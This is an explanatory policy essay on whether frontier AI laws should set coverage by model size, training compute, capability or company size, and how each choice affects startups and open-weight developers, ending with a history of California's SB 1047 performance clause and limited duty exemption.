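# Regulating AI by training compute or capability instead of model size: effects on startups and open-source developers

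## What a rule can count: model size, training compute, capability or company size

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and coding assistants. California and New York have enacted such laws, Illinois has since approved one, and the European Union included similar duties in its 2024 AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, found four recurring duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risk. It found much less agreement on who must meet them.

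A law's coverage rule determines who must comply. Without one, OpenAI and a graduate student training a toy model would face the same paperwork. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, describes the usual form of such a rule, which sets a threshold for some quantity and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are common in other fields of law. US labor law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve supervises US banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely. Thresholds always match risk only roughly, because risk rises gradually while legal requirements change abruptly at the threshold, and because legislatures can only use quantities that someone can measure.

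### Four things to measure

Model size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A "70B" model has 70 billion of them.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People sometimes confuse this total with a speed because chip makers quote their products in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, the chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's heavier duties begin. Developers reach it in months because they run thousands of chips at once.

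Capability means what the finished model can do, and measuring it requires testing the model. *The California Report* gives the example of a benchmark for spotting software vulnerabilities, which could identify models that would help with cyberattacks. A rule based on capability covers any model that performs at the stated level, however little compute was used to train it.

A company test applies to the developer rather than the model, and measures its revenue, its spending or sometimes its head count. Several American laws now combine a revenue threshold with a compute threshold. A rule could also count users, as the EU does when it singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The EU's AI Act also lets regulators consider a model's reach.

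These quantities become known at different times, which matters to a small firm trying to plan. A developer chooses the parameter count and can estimate the compute before training starts. Capability can be tested only once there is a model, and users can be counted only after release. As *The California Report* points out, a developer that learns late that a law applies cannot go back and handle its training data differently.

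### Estimating training compute

Nobody has to count operations one at a time. For the language models in use today there is a standard approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A token is a chunk of text, typically a word or part of one.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains where the 6 comes from. Running a token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

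A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is also dense. For its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same training budget Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

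The remaining example is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network is split into smaller subnetworks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. A developer can therefore build a model with a very large number of parameters but use compute only for the ones active at each step. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active at a time, according to the model profiles in *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026). Training a model of that shape on 15.5 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12), or 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

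| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 100 billion parameters? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No |

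The trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model is the largest of the three but used the least training compute. A size threshold would cover it first, and one low enough to cover the 70B model would cover all three. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers only Llama. If a legislature gradually lowered that threshold, it would cover the 70B model next and the mixture-of-experts model last.

Several recent models combine a large size with relatively little training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Trinity Large at 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Trinity Large is almost exactly the size of Llama 3.1 405B but took about a thirtieth of the compute. Two Korean models from the summer of 2026 are similar. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and 10 trillion training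 tokens, which works out to 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and about 8.5 trillion tokens, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models are far larger than the dense 70B model but took a fraction of its compute.

An easy mistake is to put the total parameter count into the formula. For the trillion-parameter model, this gives 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 31 times too high and puts the model well over a threshold that it is actually well below. A startup that made this mistake could prepare for duties it does not have.

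### What the formula leaves out

Some of the gaps are small. The formula ignores the computation that grows with the length of the training texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on moderate-length texts, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Developers can also check the result by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved (usually 20% to 60%). The two methods tend to agree, and even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the answers stay within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to tell 3 × 10^24 from 4 × 10^25, but not to show whether a developer with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 is below a threshold of 10^25.

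The larger gap is that the formula covers one training run, while modern models are trained in several stages. The main run ("pre-training") is followed by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers also use compute to generate training data with models. The AI Act uses the cumulative amount, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to include. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for failed experiments, safety evaluations and publicly available synthetic data does not count. The Commission accepts any estimation method that is accurate to within 30%.

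Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pre-training compute. They argue that later stages are small, usually around 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of, and that re-measuring after every round of fine-tuning is impractical. The second argument still has force, especially for small developers who fine-tune often. The first is much weaker now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was used after pre-training.

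A count of training operations does not reflect data quality, so a token of junk adds as much to the total as a token of carefully chosen mathematics. It also excludes the compute a model uses while answering, which developers increasingly rely on to get better results from the same model.

### Where the law has used size

EU law comes closest to a size rule. Recital 98, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes models with "at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to count as general-purpose AI. Such models are subject to the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright. Size appears again in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission weighs when deciding whether to designate a model as posing "systemic risk", the category with the heavy duties. The annex, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose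 AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists the number of parameters first, before the data set and the training compute.

When the Commission turned the recital into guidelines developers could apply, though, it dropped the parameter count. The guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasoned that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a single threshold is enough, and that the many developers who must check their own status need a simple test. It chose 10^23 FLOP as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data.

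Two of the guidelines' own reference models show how loose that equivalence is. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The other has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Of the two, a billion-parameter rule would cover only the larger, while the 10^23 FLOP threshold covers only the smaller. Neither is a mixture-of-experts model, so even ordinary dense models can rank differently by size and compute, because developers train them on very different amounts of data.

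The Commission also changed the figure after its public consultation. An earlier draft drew on several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission decided were unrepresentative because academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them purely for research. The threshold was therefore partly a decision about which small developers to leave out of the rules.

Heim and Koessler give two more reasons to doubt model size as a regulatory measure. Mixture-of-experts designs can multiply the parameter count without a matching gain in ability. Developers can also prune a finished model, removing parameters that contribute little, to get under a size limit with a model that works about as well as before. A compute limit is harder to evade because cutting the operations in a training run usually produces a worse model. In their first-pass ranking, which rests on judgment rather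 than measurement, parameter count has a "low to medium" correlation with risk and training compute a modestly higher one, "medium".

The one advantage of model size is that anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Training compute depends partly on the number of training tokens, which nobody outside the developer can count, so enforcing a compute threshold often depends on what the developer reports or on records from whoever owns the chips.

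### Who gets out by training cheaply

The choice that matters most for startups is between compute and capability. A compute line exempts whoever trains cheaply. A capability test does not.

Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a startup reaches the same test scores with 5 × 10^24 by using cleaner data and some distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A 10^25 threshold imposes duties on the large company but not on the startup, though the two models can do the same things. A capability test would cover both or neither. The EU's accounting widens the gap between counted compute and capability, since the Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model. As methods improve, more developers can match larger training runs while staying below the threshold.

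Whether exempting smaller models is a strength or a weakness depends on the law's purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts it as an advantage that a compute threshold can target potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. But when Governor Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047 in 2024, he warned that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false comfort while smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous.

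The EU uses both capability and training compute. Formally, its heavy duties apply to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer above this threshold can argue that its model is not that capable, and the Commission can designate a model below it that is. A European startup that uses little training compute is therefore probably exempt from these duties, but it cannot be completely sure.

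### Open weights, open source and other people's models

Small developers meet these rules in two roles, as people who release models and as people who build on them.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" in the strict sense requires more, including the code and a free licence. *The California Report* gives examples of different degrees of openness. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is fully open, and Meta's Llama 3.3 is open-weight. OpenAI let customers use GPT-4 over the internet but kept its parameters private, and Google's Gopher was fully closed. People often call both fully open and open-weight models "open source", which causes trouble when a legal exemption depends on the term.

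In the EU, the Commission exempts a model from documentation duties, and a foreign developer from appointing an EU representative, if the licence lets people use, modify and share the model without monetisation and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The developer does not have to publish the training code, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model counts as a systemic risk, so a new model with Llama 3.1 405B's compute could not normally use it, while the trillion-parameter model in the table could.

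Most small developers never train a large model from scratch, because they cannot afford to. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. The model is free to download, and adapting it takes much less compute than training it. Heim and Koessler write that fine-tuning usually takes 1% of the compute used for training, which would be about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP for a model of that size. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines, as quoted by the news site PYMNTS, that "many organisations and individuals" modify models that somebody else developed.

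A startup that fine-tunes an existing model will use far less than 10^25 FLOP, so a compute threshold covers the startup only if the law also counts the compute used to train the original model. A capability test would cover a startup that has downloaded a very strong model, no matter who paid to train it.

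## The case for a training compute line

The main defenders of a compute line agree with its critics that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe three links between compute and harm. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions. Lower loss usually brings more capability, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Only the first link is fairly smooth. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim co-wrote, reports for example that early models in the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then scores jumped in models trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

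Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend using it because a law needs a cheap, early way to identify the few models worth examining, and they think the alternatives are worse at this.

### Reading the law off a budget

Developers can estimate compute before training, so a company that expects to cross the line can tighten its security before it has a model that someone could steal.

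Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. At that rate, a startup with $500,000 for its training run could afford about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a fourteenth of the EU's 10^25 line and less than a hundredth of 10^26. If the law counts only compute, founders and investors can calculate from the training budget that the startup is exempt.

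The $7 million figure is on the low side because it assumes chips at $1.80 an hour, which Heim and Koessler call optimistic, and leaves out staff and everything except the final run. But computing is getting cheaper. They cite a finding that the number of operations per dollar on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that rate has held, the same 10^25 run would cost about $3 million at the end of 2026, and the 10^26 run about $30 million. Plenty of startups can raise $3 million, so the claim that a compute line spares small firms is much stronger for a line at 10^26 than for one at 10^25.

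Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that a regulator could use those hours to estimate total operations. Developers would not have to hand over training data or a model's design. When the article came out, the industry had no standard way to measure or audit compute, so this was more a practical possibility than a working system.

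### Compute selects, tests decide

Training compute is a crude measure, so defenders of a compute line want it to decide very little. They propose a two-stage filter that uses compute to select the models developers must test, then bases any restrictions on the test results.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer shortly after Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, explains how a training compute line would work. The concern is abilities that no model has yet but some model may soon have, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The article suggested setting the line above the compute used for GPT-4 and below what GPT-5 would probably need. Developers would test every model above the line. If the tests found nothing dangerous, regulators could raise it for the next generation.

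Without a training compute line, someone would have to test every new model to find out which ones were dangerous, and Transformer calls that a "death knell for many startups". Most of the effort would go into testing predictably harmless models. The article gives no cost figures, and the strength of its argument depends on how much testing a capability-based rule would require of a small developer.

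Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Regulators can fairly require a company that crosses a compute line to notify the government, run tests and take a few precautions, such as guarding the model's weights. If the tests show that the model is harmless, the company should be able to drop the precautions. The US Environmental Protection Agency already works this way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does.

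Laws have followed the design unevenly. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, came close. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The EU goes further by requiring developers of models above 10^25 operations to reduce risks as well as assess them. Heim and Koessler hoped that the EU's codes of practice would tie the heavier measures to test results.

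A startup below the line would still have to obey copyright law, ordinary liability law and any rules on how companies use AI in hiring. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on training compute.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds*, which defends a training compute line, suggests that some duties might start at a lower line for open-weight models, because other people can train them further and the original developer cannot take them back. A volunteer group releasing an open model could then face duties that a closed competitor with the same training budget would not.

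### Small models keep getting better

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argues that compute is not good enough even for sorting models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the thresholds governments have set "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere, which trains models and so has a stake in where the line falls, summarized the essay for lawmakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

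Hooker's main evidence is a public leaderboard of open models. Over two years, the best daily score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77%. More and more large models scored below the best small one. Falcon 180B, for instance, scored lower than Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model less than a twentieth of its size.

These comparisons are mostly about model size, and the gap in training compute is narrower. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 8B therefore took about a fifth as much compute by the 6 × N × D formula. That gap still weakens the case for a fixed line, because a fivefold reduction would take a model from 4 × 10^25 FLOP to below the EU's threshold.

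Hooker also argues that nobody can say why the line belongs at 10^25 or 10^26. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, reliably predict only a model's loss. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably as compute grew, while others have improved erratically. To justify a particular number, a legislature would need to know at what level of compute dangerous abilities appear, and researchers cannot say.

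Heim and Koessler partly answer Hooker's request for a scientific justification of the threshold. They describe a regulator choosing a number by looking at existing models. In 2024, a regulator who thought models like GPT-4 deserved a closer look would have set the line at 10^25, while one who thought no existing model did would have set it at 10^26. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it relies on a judgment about particular models and doesn't provide the scientific justification Hooker wants.

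A single line also treats different kinds of developers unequally. Hooker notes that a multilingual model needs more compute for each language it covers, so the line burdens developers who serve many languages more. Biology models need much less compute than chatbots, and the Biden order gave them a separate line at 10^23 operations. One biology model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that much compute without any obvious increase in danger. A developer could also avoid the lower line by keeping biological sequences under half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether compute lines make sense in biology.

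Some of Hooker's objections are now weaker. For example, Hooker objected that no government had explained how to count operations, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines now do so in some detail.

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed line with one that moves. Each year regulators would score models on an index of several measures and examine roughly the top 5% to 10%. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the cutoff moves as incomes change. A percentile would keep the regulator's workload steady. One disadvantage for startups is that they could not know whether their model was in the top tenth until they had trained it and seen what everyone else released that year.

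The defenders' general reply to Hooker is that a filter only has to catch the models where new dangers are likely to appear first. Transformer grants that small models sometimes beat large ones, but says the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If so, Hooker's leaderboard shows how fast other models catch up, but it doesn't show that a compute line would miss the first model with a new ability.

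### Efficiency tricks and merged models

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, objects to the incentives that a compute line creates. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares compute lines with US banking law, which treats banks differently according to how much capital they hold. Banks generally want to grow, so few will stay small just to avoid regulation. But every AI company already wants to spend less on compute, and a compute line gives it one more reason to do so.

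Startups and universities have the strongest motive to save compute, and researchers publish new ways to do it almost every week. One of Ball's examples is model merging. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used an automated search to combine existing open models into a new one that scored higher than any of them. Merging takes very little compute because nobody trains the new model from scratch. Ball admitted it was too early to say how widely the technique would work.

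Heim and Koessler consider better methods ordinary progress rather than evasion. This answers the worry about evasion, since cutting compute without better methods still weakens the model. It does not answer Ball's larger point, because a dangerous model is no less dangerous when it results from ordinary progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

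As with fine-tuning, whether a merged model crosses the line depends partly on how the law is written. A merged model can land well above the line if the law adds up the compute used to train its parent models, but its total is close to zero if the law counts only the compute used for the merge.

Ball later raised decentralized training, in which developers spread one training run over many sites. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball says compute lines were fine for the Biden order's temporary purpose of getting a few big companies to talk to the government, but doubts that they can support rules with real costs. Transformer considers secret training unlikely, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems right for large companies, but it is less reassuring about a loose group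 of volunteers pooling their chips, since no single participant may know the total compute used.

### What belongs in the count

The EU wrote its rule when pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and policy writers from Google DeepMind described three ways a simple count of training compute had stopped matching what models could do.

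Some training operations add far more capability than others. The clearest case is reasoning training, which mostly uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though o1 also ran longer on each answer.

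Suppose a startup pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses 10% more compute for reasoning training. The total, 8.8 × 10^24, is still under the EU's line, but the model may perform like one from a much larger run. Other simple measures have the same weakness. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI labs set common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

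Counts of training compute leave out some of the compute behind a model. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run the teacher to produce outputs, and to train the student on those outputs. If these take 5 × 10^25, 1 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only the student's training gives 4 × 10^24. Adding the teacher's outputs gives 5 × 10^24, and adding the teacher's own training gives 5.5 × 10^25, more than five times the EU's line. A student can need far less compute than its teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute.

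Compute spent on synthetic data is similarly hard to count. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that generating training text with GPT-4o took the equivalent of about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU counts some of this compute, while the Biden order counted none. Neither approach neatly fits newer methods. For example, Kimi K2's developers used models to generate whole practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules. According to Epoch, current rules also leave out the potentially large amount of compute used to build reward models, which are separate models that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

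A stricter count would close these gaps but put some burden on small developers. A startup that distills from another company's model usually can't find out how much compute was used to train that model. If that compute counted, the startup could no longer determine its legal position from its own budget.

Tools add capability after training ends without changing the training compute count. A model that can search the web or run code does better than the same model without those tools, and Epoch AI cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, as an example. Heim and Koessler would have evaluators test models with such improvements in place, but models below the compute line never reach the testing stage.

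Transformer suggests two ways to fix the compute line. The law could count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even the compute a model uses to answer questions. Alternatively, it could cover models below the line whose abilities are similar to those of models above it, as versions of S.B. 1047 did. The article calls this clause "a bit of a fudge", but the problem is more serious for startups. A founder with an efficient model would have to test it to find out whether the law applied, which is the burden the compute line was supposed to remove.

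Epoch and its co-authors want to keep compute lines. They expect the most advanced abilities to continue appearing where companies use the most compute, and they see the amount of compute as a way to choose which models to examine. But they doubt that moving the line would be enough, because researchers don't know how much capability each kind of training adds.

### Keeping, raising or lowering the line

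Defenders of a compute threshold usually answer worries that it will become outdated by saying that regulators can change it. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold as technology develops, and S.B. 1047 would have given a California agency a similar power. But it is hard for regulators to know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

A fixed line will cover more developers each year, because companies spend more on training and each dollar buys more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU's line by the end of 2028. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 line "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

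Raising the compute line as the largest training runs grow would keep startups exempt. Transformer is referring to a rising line when it says that only a handful of companies would have to comply. Ball thinks such a rule would achieve little, because the biggest companies already test their models and smaller companies would soon reach the same abilities with too little compute to cross the line.

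Lowering the compute line over time would keep the law aimed at the same abilities as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Even if it only halved each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. With chips also getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the cost would fall from $70 million to about $3 million. Lowering the line to match would therefore bring in companies with only a few million dollars to spend.

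Heim and Koessler acknowledge a "regulatory dilemma" in which better algorithms are a reason both to lower the line, because smaller training runs become dangerous, and to raise it, because more small developers can afford to cross it. They add that there could be better reasons to raise the line, for instance if tests show that models above it are harmless or society gets better at defending itself. Transformer's article leaves the long-term question aside in a footnote and defends the line only as a way to catch new dangers when they first appear.

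Settling on a compute threshold would be easier if it adjusted automatically. One option is to set it at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth, so that it rises as training runs grow. Another is to use "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in law for now because there is no agreed way to measure it. S.B. 1047 instead required a training cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, which protected small developers however cheap compute became.

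Moving the line also makes it less predictable, which weakens its main benefit to a startup. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that Congress could let an agency change the number first and take public comments afterward, so that regulators can act fast. A large company can absorb a sudden change, but a startup that had planned its one big training run to stay under the line could find, halfway through, that the line had been lowered and the run would now cross it.

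## The case for a capability test, and what it asks of a small developer

A compute threshold needs regular adjustment because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of compute. A capability test measures what the model can do, which is where any harm would come from. Supporters of such a test argue that if two models can each guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, their developers should have the same duties, even if one model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the other 5 × 10^24.

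The cheaper model could even be the more dangerous one, because a ten-person company probably can't protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service. Small developers also often publish their weights, and nobody can recall them after that. A capability test removes one of Ball's worries, the legal incentive to stay just under a compute threshold. It can also exempt a company that spent heavily on a model with no dangerous abilities. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would already miss some of the strongest models, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than that.

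A legislature can base a capability test on general performance, measured by scores on broad benchmarks, or on specific dangerous abilities. Measuring general performance takes little extra work because developers already run the benchmarks, but a model that is good at mathematics doesn't necessarily have abilities that would help a terrorist. Testing for dangerous abilities measures what the law is meant to address, but it requires specialists in weapons or cyberattacks. The early drafts of California's SB 1047 used general performance to help decide which models the bill covered, and dangerous abilities to decide which of those models could be exempted.

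### How SB 1047 lost its performance clause

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance on benchmarks" commonly used for the leading models. Another paragraph added models that fell short on one benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability". Ball asked in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* what a model had to be similar to.

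The March 20 version of the bill dropped the "otherwise similar" paragraph and covered models with "similar or greater performance" compared with one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, explains that training was becoming more efficient, so 10^26 operations might soon be too high a threshold to catch the models that mattered. Naming a year tied the threshold to the ability of a model trained with that much compute in 2024. If a developer in 2027 matched that ability with 4 × 10^24 operations, the bill would cover the model.

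The new clause covered a model trained with computing power "sufficiently large" that one could expect the stated performance. Read literally, the clause depended on how well a model trained with that much computing power should perform under current methods, not on how the finished model scored. That is close to the "effective compute" that Heim and Koessler thought nobody could yet measure well enough for a law. The wording remained in the April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the Senate passed the bill on May 21.

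By then the performance clause had become a main target of the bill's critics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (May 29, 2024) called the bill's scope vague and said startups had good reason to fear it would spread. It quoted the "otherwise similar general capability" wording, which the legislature had already removed, but its complaint that regulators would decide what "similar" meant still applied.

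In early June, Wiener gave way at a town hall covered by Transformer. He said "We're not looking to cover startups" and announced that the bill would apply only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. The June 5 text deleted the performance clause and covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributes the deletion to fears that the clause would cover smaller models over time.

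Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, called this "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The old text covered any model that met either of two conditions, and the performance condition became easier to meet each year. The new text required a model to meet both, and the $100 million condition became harder to meet each year because the same money bought more compute. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations already cost $70 million, the same figure Heim and Koessler give. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition was already stricter than the compute condition. Mowshowitz expected little practical effect at first, since the biggest companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model.

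Two days after the new text introduced this concession, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that AI entrepreneurs were stepping up their campaign against the bill.

On June 18, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed letting a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. The committee reasoned that the threshold might need to fall if models trained with 10^25 operations became able to cause a catastrophe, or rise if models at 10^26 turned out to be harmless. But the agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold, so it could not have used this power to cover a model that cost less.

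Both houses passed the bill in late August. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". It had a separate rule for fine-tuned models. Inside Global Tech describes the cost condition as a way to exclude small companies' models.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, summarized his reasons as concerns about which models it covered. He warned that small models could be just as dangerous as large ones, which was an argument for the clause that Wiener had deleted in June to reassure startups. But Newsom might not have signed the April text either. According to an encyclopedia entry on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, he also objected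 that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and no version of the coverage rule depended on that.

### The limited duty exemption

Until June, a developer whose model met the coverage rule could still claim an exemption from most of the duties, called a "positive safety determination" in the February text and a "limited duty exemption" in the April text. To claim it, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, even after other people modified it.

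The bill defined hazardous capabilities narrowly. A model had to make it much easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered that much damage from crimes a model committed on its own, and other threats of similar severity.

A developer could claim the exemption after training by testing the model, or before training by comparing the planned model with one that already had an exemption. In the second case, the developer could skip most of the bill's requirements by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that the planned model would score lower than the exempt model on all the relevant benchmarks and would have no greater general capability.

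Suppose a large laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, tests it and finds nothing hazardous. A startup then plans a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that should reach the 2024 bar but be less capable than the laboratory's model. The bill covers the startup, but it can cite the laboratory's exemption and go ahead. If the laboratory had found that its model gave real help with biological weapons, the startup would have no exemption to cite and would have to take precautions and test its own model. Mowshowitz thought this handled harmless models very well, because a developer whose model was less capable than one already found safe only had to say so.

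The exemption was less secure for a startup than that suggests. The bill also allowed a comparison with a model outside its scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", but this was almost useless to a startup covered by the performance clause. The startup's model was in scope because it performed at the 2024 bar, so any model outside the scope would normally be weaker. The startup therefore needed another company to have an exempt model. The February text required every developer of a covered model to determine whether it qualified for an exemption, but the April text made this optional. If a leading laboratory chose to comply instead of claiming an exemption, smaller developers could be left with no model to compare theirs to. The comparison also had to hold on "all benchmarks", so a startup whose model was unusually good at coding could fail it on a single score.

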